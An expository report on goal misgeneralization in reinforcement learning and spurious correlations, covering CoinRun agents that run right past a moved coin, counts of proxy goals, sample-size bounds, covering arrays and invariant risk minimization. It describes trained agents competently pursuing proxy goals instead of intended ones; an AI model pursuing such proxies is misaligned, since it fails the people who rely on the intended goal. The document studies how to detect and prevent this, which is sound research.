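# How much environment diversity is needed as correlated features multiply

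## Levels, features and proxy goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. When several features of the training world always occur together with the reward, an agent can learn to pursue any one of them and score equally well, so its score doesn't show which one it is pursuing. The difference appears only later, in situations where those features no longer occur together.

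The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the agent on contact. Collecting the coin earns a fixed reward, the only one in the game, and ends the level. The designers want the agent to get the coin, but an agent that dodges the obstacles and keeps running right also reaches the coin every time and earns the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels with the coin at the far right. When they then placed the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it.

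A *level* is one concrete instance of a training world, such as a single CoinRun map with its particular platforms, crates and monsters. An *environment* is a source of training data with its own statistics. All CoinRun levels together form one environment, and so does a hospital that supplies X-ray images, a home where a robot practises, or a software sandbox for a language-model agent. The literature often mixes the two words, as when Cobbe and colleagues write "the number of training environments" but are counting levels. The difference matters because one environment can supply billions of levels that all share the same quirk.

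A *feature* is any property of a level that an agent could detect and act on, such as the coin's colour, its position, or the wall behind it. A *factor* is a feature whose value the designer can set. In the original game, the coin's position is a feature but not a factor. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made it a factor by changing the game so that they could set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length. The coin then dropped until it landed on something solid.

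A *proxy goal* is a goal other than the intended one that earns nearly the same reward in training. "Go right" is a proxy in CoinRun. "Go to the tall wall" would also earn full reward in the version that Langosco and colleagues used for training, because the coin there is always next to a wall. Each proxy relies on a *spurious correlation*, which is a link between a feature and the reward (or, for a classifier, the label) that holds in training but can fail elsewhere. Shah and colleagues mention an image classifier whose training photographs showed wolves only in snow, so snow became a cue for the label "wolf". *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, where an irrelevant cue in a question can make the agent more likely to call a tool, such as web search, when it doesn't need to.

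*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. An agent that gets stuck against an unfamiliar crate doesn't count, because that is a failure of capability. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues require that the agent's path be better explained by pursuit of some goal than by mechanically following a fixed rule. Shah and colleagues, whose definition also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning, add that the agent must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. Specification gaming doesn't count either, because there the designers reward the wrong thing. CoinRun's reward is correct, since it is given only for getting the coin, but it is underspecified because more than one goal fits it.

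When the coin is halfway along a level, an agent that goes right may jump over it and earn nothing. A level where this happens is *disambiguating* for the proxy "go right", because pursuing the proxy there earns clearly less than pursuing the intended goal. But if the coin lies on the only path to the right, an agent that runs right still collects it, so the level is not disambiguating.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version, using "distinguishing" for "disambiguating". A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it earns under the true goal, with later rewards counting for less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing by a margin C if at least one policy that is optimal for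 the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return. Only one such policy is required because others that are optimal for the proxy may also earn the true reward by luck.

The classification is always relative to one proxy. For example, a level with the coin in the middle of the map can distinguish the goal of getting the coin from "go right", but not from "go to whatever is round and yellow", because the coin is still round and yellow.

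### Why a million levels can share one correlation

A program builds CoinRun levels from random choices, a technique called procedural generation. A number called the seed determines each level, and there are 2^32 seeds, so the game has about 4.3 billion levels. In the 2019 version, the program first picks a random difficulty from 1 to 3, which controls the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear.

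CoinRun later became one of the sixteen games in Procgen, a test suite that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. According to their description, the game's generator varies the number and types of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and types of obstacles. It always places the coin at the far right.

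Each new seed therefore produces a new map with the coin at the right end. Drawing more seeds adds variety only in the features the generator already varies. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels by default, and Shah and colleagues drew on the first 10^8 − 1. With the coin in its default place, "get the coin" and "go right" coincide on all of these levels, and would coincide on any more drawn the same way. Langosco and colleagues conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

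How much a researcher can do about this depends on their access to the generator. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes black-box generation, where the researcher picks only seeds, from controllable generation, where the researcher sets factors directly. With seeds alone, the only meaningful choice about the training set is its size. To move the coin, somebody has to edit the generator so that the coin's position is a factor instead of a constant.

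### What "diversity" can mean

"More diverse training data" can refer to any of three quantities, and a training set can have a lot of one and none of another.

The simplest kind of diversity is the number of distinct levels, which affects whether the agent learns a skill or memorizes particular maps. The usual measure of this is the *generalization gap*, performance on training levels minus performance on unseen levels from the same generator. Kirk and colleagues caution that a gap of zero does not imply good performance, since an agent acting at random would have one too. In CoinRun, an agent that has perfectly learned to "go right" has a gap of zero because the unseen levels also have their coins at the right end. The number of levels can therefore determine whether the agent learns to play CoinRun, but not which goal it learns.

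The *disambiguating share*, α, is the fraction of training levels that are disambiguating for a given proxy. It determines how much reward an agent loses during training by pursuing the proxy, and so how strongly training discourages it. Suppose the coin is worth 10, a flawless right-runner misses it in every disambiguating level, and one level in a thousand is disambiguating. The right-runner then averages 9.99, while a flawless coin-seeker averages 10. Under *domain randomization*, the standard method of training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution, adding levels doesn't change α, so the right-runner's average is the same with a hundred thousand levels as with a hundred million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also use β, the same share among the levels the agent meets after training. They are mainly interested in the case where α is close to zero and β is close to one, so that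 a proxy that lost almost no reward in training fails almost everywhere in use.

The remaining quantity is the number of factors that vary independently, which determines which proxies the training levels can provide any evidence against. In one of the maze tasks of Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns its reward at a yellow diagonal line that appears in a random place. Because the line's position varies, no fixed location can serve as a proxy, but its colour and shape stay the same, so "go to the yellow thing" works exactly as well as "go to the line". Brown and Young (2026) build a family of such tasks in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their goal objects come in three colours and four shapes, giving twelve combinations, and in the simplest version an agent trains with just one of them, say a red cross, in a new maze every time. As they point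 out, the training objective places no constraint on what such an agent does in a maze with two unfamiliar objects, for instance a red ring and a black cross. The reward and training data would be the same whether the designer meant "cross" or "red".

The word "independently" is important. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulated world with adjustable friction and gravity. In some training levels, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1; in the others, gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. Each factor takes all its values somewhere in training, but no level combines low friction with low gravity. On a chart with one factor on each axis, the training levels form an L. Adding more levels of these two kinds makes the L denser but doesn't fill in the square. Features of a goal can be correlated in the same way. If a designer varied the coin's position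 and colour but painted every left-hand coin red and every right-hand coin yellow, colour would still predict position.

### Perfect and imperfect correlations

A correlation is *perfect* when no training level breaks it (α is zero for the corresponding proxy) and *imperfect* when a few levels do (α is small but positive). In default CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so the correlation between the two is perfect. If the generator put the coin elsewhere in one of every ten thousand levels, the correlation would be imperfect, though someone watching the agent train would probably not notice.

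When a proxy correlates perfectly with the intended goal, the training data contain nothing that favours the goal over the proxy, so neither longer training nor more levels of the same kind can help. The outcome then depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be favoured when they rely on simpler features than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback. The chosen architecture might happen to favour the coin, but the designer has no evidence from training that it did.

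An imperfect correlation leaves some evidence against the proxy in the data, but training must be sensitive enough to respond to it. This evidence can be spread across all the levels instead of confined to a few exceptional ones. In Keys and Chests, another maze task of Langosco and colleagues, the agent collects keys, spends one key on each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. The training levels contain twice as many chests as keys, so every key is worth having and "collect keys" is a good guide to behaviour almost throughout. Still, a key by itself never earns anything, so each training level holds a little evidence against the proxy. In a level with more keys than chests, collecting the surplus keys wastes time, so the two goals lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built their own version, therefore classify levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as only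 approximately non-distinguishing, and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as mostly distinguishing.

A perfect correlation becomes imperfect only if someone adds levels that break it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include these disambiguating levels once someone or something has identified them, and that the reward remains reliable there. They don't assume that the designer knows the proxy in advance. Both assumptions are easy to meet in a maze but harder to meet for features nobody thought to consider. Shah and colleagues note that every training set holds countless things constant, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major world war, and that a learned goal may come to depend on any of them. They consider anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment a core difficulty of the approach.

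### How fast the required diversity must grow

CoinRun is usually described as having one intended goal and one proxy, which can be separated by moving the coin. In a richer environment, more features occur together with the reward during training. The coin may be yellow, round, at the right end, next to a wall, and the last object the agent meets. Let k be the number of these features. The natural candidates for how the diversity needed to single out the intended goal grows with k are log k, k and 2^k.

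At a logarithmic rate, doubling the number of features adds a constant number of levels to the requirement. At a linear rate, each new feature adds a constant number, and at an exponential rate, each new feature doubles the total. Leaving constant factors aside, thirty features would require about 5 levels at the logarithmic rate, 30 levels at the linear rate and 1.07 billion levels at the exponential rate. Some agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2019 drew CoinRun seeds without limit, and each encountered about two million distinct levels during training. If every combination of two-valued features needed its own level, two million levels (roughly 2^21) would cover about twenty-one features, and the game's entire stock of seeds would cover thirty-two. At a linear rate, that many features would require only a tiny fraction of the two million levels.

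Which rate applies depends partly on what the designer controls. A designer who can set every factor can build a single level that breaks many correlations at once, but one who collects data from hospitals or homes has to take the combinations that occur there. It also depends on the proxies, since a learner that might follow any combination of features can go wrong in far more ways than one that follows a single feature. Finally, it depends on whether the training process responds to a loss as small as the difference between 10 and 9.99.

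## How proxies multiply with features, and how many levels refute them

The number of possible proxies grows much faster than the number of features, because an agent can follow combinations of features as well as single ones. But one level can refute many proxies at once. The number of levels a designer needs depends on how many proxies each level refutes, and it grows far more slowly than the number of proxies.

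A simplified game makes it easy to calculate how the number of proxies grows with the number of features, and how many levels it takes to refute them. The agent starts in the middle of a map, and a coin lies at either the left or the right end. Each level also has k other features with two possible values each, such as whether a tall wall stands at the left or the right end and whether the sky is blue or purple. A proxy is any rule that uses these k features to pick an end and ignores the coin. A level refutes a proxy when the proxy picks the end that has no coin. The game and the arithmetic based on it are original to this report; results from the literature are credited to their authors by name.

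### Counting the proxies

The simplest proxies, such as "go to the end with the tall wall", follow a single feature, so k features give k of them. Each also has an opposite, such as "go to the end without the tall wall", but if the wall usually stands beside the coin, ordinary training levels refute the opposite straight away.

An agent could also respond to a combination of features, for example by going right when the tall wall is on the right and the sky is purple, and left otherwise. A *signed combination* is a set of features with a required value for each. A hundred features give 200 signed combinations of one feature, 19,800 of two and 1,293,600 of three, or 1,313,600 in total. With k features, the number of combinations of t features grows roughly like k^t, so doubling the number of features multiplies the number of triples by about eight. If combinations can be any size, there are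 3^k of them, because each feature must have its first value, must have its second, or doesn't matter.

The largest class contains every possible rule. A rule assigns "left" or "right" to each of the 2^k combinations of values that k two-valued features can take, so there are 2^(2^k) rules. Two features allow 16 rules and five allow about 4.3 billion. With twenty features, the number of rules has more than 315,000 digits.

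### Why large datasets contain unwanted correlations

The designer of an invented game decides how many features it has, but photographs and texts have more features than anyone could list. Some of these features will correlate with each other whatever the data are about. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, proved that every sufficiently large database contains correlations of any type an analyst specifies. They were responding to the claim that correlations could replace scientific theory given enough data.

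Calude and Longo's proof uses Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure must be before some pattern becomes unavoidable. For example, the string 01100110 has no three equal digits that are evenly spaced. Adding a 0 puts zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones in positions 3, 6 and 9. Every string of nine binary digits contains three equal, evenly spaced digits. More general theorems cover longer patterns, more symbols, and relations among groups of database entries. These theorems hold even for the output of a random number generator, so finding such a correlation is no reason to expect it to continue. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious in this sense.

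The theorems have limited consequences for training because they guarantee a pattern somewhere in the data, at a place nobody can specify in advance, and the database may have to be enormous. A proxy has to match the coin across the whole training set. A feature that the generator sets at random matches the coin in all of N levels with probability 1/2^N, which is about one in a million for 20 levels. Accidental correlations therefore become more common as features are added and less common as levels are added. With a million random features and 20 levels, about one feature would match the coin every time by luck.

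Correlations that come from how people collect data are more persistent. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied them in language datasets. They make the strict assumption that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the answer by itself. For example, "amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but it can also follow a negation or be sarcastic. They therefore treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

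In their model of bias, a person collects examples labeled 0 or 1. Whenever a certain word appears in an example labeled 0, the collector discards the example with probability r and draws another. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the label is 1 with probability 1/(2 − r), or about 52.6% if r is 0.1. Collecting more examples doesn't change this probability, but it reduces the random error in estimating it. After about 3,250 occurrences of the word, the expected share labeled 1 is three standard errors above 50%. Larger datasets therefore contain more detectable correlations, even when their collectors are no more biased.

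Gardner and colleagues looked for such correlations in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". They tested all 28,000 of its words, with a significance threshold adjusted for the number of tests, and found that very many correlated with a label. Some were strong cues, such as "nobody" for contradiction. Others were common words, such as "for" and "to", that correlated only slightly with one label. A random 24% of the data had far fewer detectable correlations.

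Trained models had learned these correlations. When the researchers gave a model single words as input, it assigned a label a higher probability for the 50 words most correlated with that label than for the 50 least correlated. The difference was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points, depending on the label. The researchers caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

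One remedy is to edit existing examples and relabel them, which is the language equivalent of moving the coin. Under strong independence assumptions, Gardner and colleagues prove that such edits can in practice remove a word's correlation with the label only if they change the label about half the time. In a dataset of yes/no questions, the median rate of label changes per word was 43%, and almost all the correlations were gone from the edited questions. In a set of film reviews, the editors changed the label every time, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals.

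Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extended the argument to combinations of words. Their example is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the four pairs, and it would then misread "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would require adding examples that give each pair the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. More generally, balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing could remove the spurious correlations and keep enough signal. They also doubt that such balancing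 would be desirable, since a model needs default assumptions, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replied to Gardner and colleagues that a correlation alone doesn't show whether a feature is harmful. In "the pizza was amazing", "pizza" and "amazing" may both correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

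Eisenstein also uses a small probabilistic grammar to show how many conditions must hold at once before no part of a sentence predicts its label. For instance, negated phrases must make up exactly half of both the positive and the negative sentences. A larger grammar adds more conditions, so in realistic language almost every word will correlate with the label to some degree. Someone who knows the task has to decide which of these correlations are dangerous.

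The coin game avoids the dilemma that Schwartz and Stanovsky describe in language, where the words that need balancing also carry the meaning. A designer can balance every other feature of the game against the coin's position, and the coin still shows where to go. Eisenstein's point applies to the game as well as to language, because the designer has to know that the coin matters and the wall doesn't.

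### How many random levels refute a list of proxies

Suppose a designer has a list of M proxies and draws training levels at random. Each level refutes each proxy with probability at least p, where p is the smallest disambiguating share α of any proxy on the list.

A given proxy survives one level with probability at most 1 − p. It survives N independent levels with probability at most (1 − p)^N, which is never more than e^(−pN). The probability that at least one of the M proxies survives can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most M·e^(−pN). If the designer accepts a risk δ that some proxy survives, it is enough that M·e^(−pN) ≤ δ. Solving for N gives

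N ≥ (ln M + ln 1/δ) / p.

This is a standard argument in learning theory. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), credits the result to Leslie Valiant. If a learner chooses among |H| hypotheses and sees (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ) random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits them all is also right about at least a fraction 1 − ε of new examples from the same source. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses the same theory to estimate how many random tests a program needs before further tests are unlikely to reach new code.

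If the generator in the coin game places the coin left or right at random, independently of everything else, any rule based on the wall and the sky will be wrong half the time, so p is exactly 1/2 for every proxy. The table gives the number of levels from the formula with δ = 0.01, for this generator and for one that rarely produces disambiguating levels.

| Proxies on the list | Number (M) | Levels if p = 1/2 | Levels if p = 0.001 |
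|---|---|---|---|
| Single features, out of 100 | 100 | 19 | about 9,200 |
| Signed combinations of up to three of 100 features | 1,313,600 | 38 | about 18,700 |
| Signed combinations of any size, 100 features | 3^100 | 229 | about 114,000 |
| All rules on 20 features | 2^1,048,576 | about 1.45 million | about 727 million |

How fast the requirement grows with k therefore depends on which proxies are on the list. It grows logarithmically for single features and combinations of limited size, linearly for combinations of any size, and in proportion to 2^k for arbitrary rules.

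Unless the proxies include arbitrary rules, their number matters much less than p. Going from 100 proxies to 1.3 million doubles the number of levels needed, while lowering p from 1/2 to 0.001 multiplies it by 500. If p = 0, the correlation is perfect and no number of levels is enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own training method, noting that a designer may need other assumptions if no level available before deployment separates the proxy from the goal.

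The formula gives a sufficient number of levels, but fewer may be enough. Using (1 − p)^N instead of e^(−pN) reduces the 19 levels in the table to 14. For arbitrary rules, the formula overestimates the number needed by far more, because it adds up the survival probabilities of rules that are almost identical. No rule can be right about two levels that agree in all twenty features but have their coins at opposite ends, and such a pair appears with 99% probability within about 4,400 levels.

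A table that is wrong in only one of 4,400 levels is refuted, but it loses almost no reward, so training does little to discourage it. Even after 1.45 million levels, the best-fitting table would pick the right end in about 80% of them.

Counting all rules equally may also be a mistake. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that neural networks generalize well because they can represent almost any rule but are biased toward simple ones. Wilson uses a bound that gives each hypothesis a prior weight, so the amount of data it requires depends on how briefly it can be described, not on how many other hypotheses exist. If we weight proxies the same way, each extra bit of description adds about 1.4 levels when p = 1/2, and refuting a proxy that takes 30 bits to describe would need 51 levels. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses related work by Mingard and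 colleagues, who found that networks with randomly sampled parameters tend to compute simple functions of binary inputs. This bias makes giant lookup tables less of a concern, but it doesn't help against "go right", which may well be simpler than the intended goal.

Aaronson thinks the theorem's most serious drawback is its assumption that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. That assumption breaks down when a proxy fails in almost no training levels but in almost all levels after deployment. A proxy that fails in one training level out of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of never failing in 10,000 randomly drawn training levels.

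### Where exponential cost returns

A long list of proxies is manageable if each one fails often, but combining cues can make failures exponentially rare. Suppose three cues each point to the wrong place in 2% of levels, independently. About 230 random levels would refute any given cue with 99% probability. An agent that follows the majority fails only when at least two cues are wrong in the same level, which has probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001184, or about 1 level in 845. Refuting the majority rule with the same 99% probability takes about 3,900 levels. With five cues, the majority is wrong in about 1 level in 12,900.

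If the agent has time to look in several places in the maze, it could go to each place a cue indicates until it finds the coin. This strategy would fail only when all three cues are wrong at once, which happens in 1 of every 125,000 levels, and refuting it would take about 576,000 levels. Each further cue of the same kind multiplies that number by 50. A designer who checked the cues one by one would find each of them wrong in 2% of levels, and could easily conclude that training discouraged relying on them.

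Another kind of rule agrees with the intended goal except in special circumstances, such as "get the coin, unless the sky is purple, the wall is on the left and the first monster walks left". If the three features vary independently, this rule goes wrong in one level out of eight. An exception that depends on t features occurs in one level out of 2^t. With 100 features, 150 random levels are enough to refute all 1.3 million rules whose exceptions depend on three features. If the exceptions depend on twenty features, about 69 million levels are enough.

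A riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which Aaronson retells, uses a rule of this kind. The hypothesis that emeralds are green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards fits every emerald anyone has seen. Its exception has p = 0, since no emerald examined before that date can refute the hypothesis.

A learner that might adopt any rule needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* gives a lower bound that Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved: the learner needs more than (d − 1)/(32ε) examples to keep its error rate below ε. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of cases for which the available rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. For arbitrary rules on k two-valued features, d equals 2^k. With twenty features and a permitted error rate of 1%, the bound is about 3.3 million examples.

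### One level in which every cue misleads

A designer who controls the generator can put the coin at the left end and make every cue point right, instead of waiting for the cues to fail together by chance. That one level refutes every single-cue proxy and the majority rule.

Suppose every cue indicates that the coin is on the right, but the coin is elsewhere. That single level can refute every rule that uses only these cues, including lookup tables, if the training set also contains an ordinary level with the same cue values and the coin on the right. Such a rule must give the same answer in both levels, so it is wrong in one of them. If three cues each fail independently 2% of the time, all three fail together in only one level in 125,000.

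A rule still works in the new level if it uses a feature the designer did not change. For example, if the coin still spins, "go to whatever spins" works as well as before. An agent might also memorize the unusual map, go left there and follow the cues everywhere else, so in practice the designer needs many different levels of this kind.

Rules that combine the coin with the cues can also fit every training level. One example is "Go to the coin if all the cues agree, and otherwise follow the wall", which fits because the cues never disagree in the training set.

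Reversing the cues in every level would create a new proxy, since "go where the cues don't point" would then always succeed. Gardner and colleagues advise changing the label in only about half of all edits, which guards against the same mistake.

### Covering arrays

To refute the mixed rules, the designer needs levels in which the cues disagree in many different ways. Trying all 2^k combinations quickly becomes impractical as k grows. Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings, and one of their solutions is the *covering array*, a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor. The array provides t-way coverage if, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one row.

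For t = 1, two rows are enough for any number of two-valued factors: one with every factor at 0 and one with every factor at 1. For t = 2, called pairwise coverage, *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives an exact formula. The number of rows required for k two-valued factors is the smallest r for which the binomial coefficient C(r − 1, ⌈r/2⌉) is at least k. Ten rows are enough for 126 factors, since C(9, 5) = 126, and twenty rows are enough for 92,378.

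The construction for ten rows is short enough to check by hand. Fill the first row with zeros. In the other nine rows, give each column a different pattern with exactly five ones, of which there are 126. Now take any two columns:

- The first row has a 0 in both.
- The two columns have ten ones between them but only nine rows to put them in, so some row has a 1 in both.
- The patterns differ but have equally many ones, so each column has a 1 in some row where the other has a 0.

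All four combinations therefore appear.

More levels are needed if they are generated at random, but the number grows in the same way. By the elimination formula, about 60 random levels would cover every pair of values of 126 factors with 99% probability. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) reports more generally that randomly filled tables can achieve t-way coverage with a number of rows that grows only logarithmically with the number of factors.

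Higher values of t require more rows. Colbourn prints a 13-row table that covers every combination of values for any three of ten two-valued factors, and Lawrence and colleagues give the minimum as 12. Testing all combinations of the ten factors would take 1,024 rows. Covering any t two-valued factors requires at least 2^t rows, and covering all k factors at once requires all 2^k. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the number of tests grows in proportion to v^t log k for k factors with v values each. NIST has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors, but it advises testers to keep the number of values per factor below about ten.

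To use a covering array against proxies, a designer has to include the coin's position among the factors. Pairwise coverage, which robotics researchers have also used to build training sets, then puts the coin at both ends for each value of every other feature. This refutes every single-feature proxy. Three-way coverage is enough to refute every rule on two features. For example, if the first word, the second word and the label are treated as three factors, Schwartz and Stanovsky's four phrases cover every pair of values but only four of the eight triples, so the two words together still predict the label.

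How large t has to be is an empirical question. In software, NIST reports that one or two factors account for most failures, and it hasn't seen a failure that involved more than six. Neural networks may need a larger t. The language models that Gardner and colleagues tested had learned slight biases from many common words, and a network that adds up many weak cues might fail only when many of them point the same way. Covering six factors at a time might not produce a level where that happens.

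### Randomizing many variables at once

Research on cause and effect also compares varying factors together with varying them one at a time. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) gives the number of experiments needed to work out all the causal relations among N variables, when each experiment randomizes some variables and observes the rest. With more than two variables, a researcher who can randomize only one variable per experiment needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case. One who can randomize any number at once needs only log2 N + 1.

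Splitting the variables into halves reduces the number of experiments needed. An experiment that randomizes exactly one of two variables shows whether that variable directly influences the other. If it randomizes neither, it shows whether the two are directly connected, and if it randomizes both, it shows nothing about the pair. The first experiment randomizes half of the variables, which tests every pair with one member in each half. The second randomizes half of each half, and so on. After log2 N experiments, every pair has been split at least once. A final experiment with no randomization shows which pairs are connected.

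For 128 variables, this takes 8 experiments instead of 127. Eberhardt and colleagues also give a formula for researchers who can randomize only a limited number of variables at once. With a limit of 16, the same 128 variables take 23 experiments.

An "experiment" here corresponds to an environment, not to a single level. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables depend on which, though in practice this would take a great deal of data. They also assume that no unmeasured variable influences several of the measured ones, that the variables don't influence one another in a loop, and that sample selection introduces no bias.

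Both covering arrays and these experiments require a list of the relevant factors and the ability to set each one independently. A factor that nobody listed has no column in the array. The maker of a game can usually move the coin, the wall and the monsters separately, although some combinations may be impossible to build. Someone who trains a classifier on hospital records can add a second hospital, but can't create one that combines the first hospital's scanner with the second hospital's patients.

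## Theorems on how many environments a classifier needs

A designer who can't list the proxies or set the factors can still compare one source of data with another. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the example of photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass varies, so it is probably spurious, while the link between cows and their shape is the same in both countries. The designer can't make this comparison once all the photographs are shuffled together.

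Several theorems give the number of environments a classifier needs as spurious features multiply. For 1,000 spurious features, the number ranges from 2 to more than 1,000, depending on how the environments differ.

### The shared model

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) sets up the model that most of these theorems share. Every example has a label, +1 or −1 (say, cow or camel), and a set of features. Given the label, each feature follows a normal distribution, and its mean for camels is the negative of its mean for cows. The means and spreads of the r *invariant* features are the same in every environment, while those of the d_s *spurious* features depend on the environment. A spurious feature can therefore predict the label well in one environment, predict it poorly in another, and be associated with the opposite label in a third.

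The learner receives d = r + d_s measurements, each a weighted sum of all these features, with weights that stay the same across environments. It can't remove the spurious features by dropping some of the measurements, so it has to find combinations of measurements in which the spurious features cancel out.

Each example is labeled with its environment, and the learner has unlimited examples from each environment. It can therefore compute every mean and correlation within an environment exactly, and only the number of environments, E, is limited. A method succeeds if it finds the best predictor that uses only the invariant features. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) calls the number of environments a method needs for this its *environment complexity*.

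Real environments have limited data. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derives a criterion for how many examples each environment needs. The number falls as environments are added, but never below a fixed minimum.

### Invariant risk minimization

Ordinary training, which this literature calls empirical risk minimization, pools the data and minimizes the average error, so it uses any feature that helps on average. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, adds a condition. It splits the predictor into a representation, which condenses the measurements, and a classifier, which turns the result into a label. In its ideal form it works as follows:

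1. Take a candidate representation.
2. For each environment separately, find the classifier with the lowest error on top of that representation.
3. Keep the representation only if a single classifier is best in every environment.
4. Among the representations that remain, choose the one with the lowest total training error.

The last step is necessary because a representation that discards everything also passes the third.

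The same idea works for predicting a number. In one example, X1 influences Y, and Y influences X2. Y equals X1 plus noise, and X2 equals Y plus noise with a variance of 1. X1 and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression that predicts Y from both variables gives X2 a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X1 alone gives X1 a weight of exactly 1 in both. IRM therefore keeps X1 and drops X2, even though X2 predicts Y much better in both environments.

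The ideal form is hard to compute because it puts one optimization problem inside another. The practical version folds the classifier into the representation and multiplies the output by a constant fixed at 1. For each environment, it measures how steeply the error changes as that constant moves away from 1, then adds the square of this slope, times a chosen weight, to the training error. If the slope is zero in every environment, rescaling the output wouldn't reduce the error in any of them.

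Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if a linear representation keeps r independent combinations of d measurements and passes the test in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, it passes in all environments. With 10 invariant and 1,000 spurious features, the theorem requires about 1,100 environments. They call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

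In one of those experiments, Colored MNIST, the task is to tell images of the handwritten digits 0–4 from images of 5–9. The researchers changed a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured the images red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Colour is a single spurious feature, and Rosenfeld and colleagues later proved that the threshold for one such feature is also two environments.

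Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a linear requirement. With ten spurious dimensions and three training environments, IRM in most cases estimated the correct weights orders of magnitude more accurately than ordinary training. However, the environments differed only in how noisy the variables were, so all ten dimensions shifted together.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on text, again with two training environments. They created one shortcut at a time, for example by inserting marker words that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the shortcut reversed in the test data, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data that resembled the training data, it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points. They trained only a linear layer on top of a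 fixed language model, which is close to the setting of the theorems. Earlier studies they review used natural environments, such as text genres, and found little or no consistent advantage for IRM.

### As many unknowns as equations

With several spurious features, a learner can combine them so that their changes across environments cancel. Suppose the spurious features are the amount of grass and the amount of fencing in a photograph, each measured by a score with a variance of 1. In the first environment, cows have an average grass score of 1 and an average fence score of 0.5. In the second, these averages are swapped. Camels have the opposite averages in both. The sum of the two scores then averages 1.5 for cows and −1.5 for camels in both environments. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both, so the sum passes IRM's test, but that classifier would fail in a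 country where camels stand in fenced pastures.

A third environment, where both scores average 1 for cows, rules out the sum, which now averages 2. The only weighting of the two scores that has the same average in all three environments is zero for both, so IRM can't use either feature.

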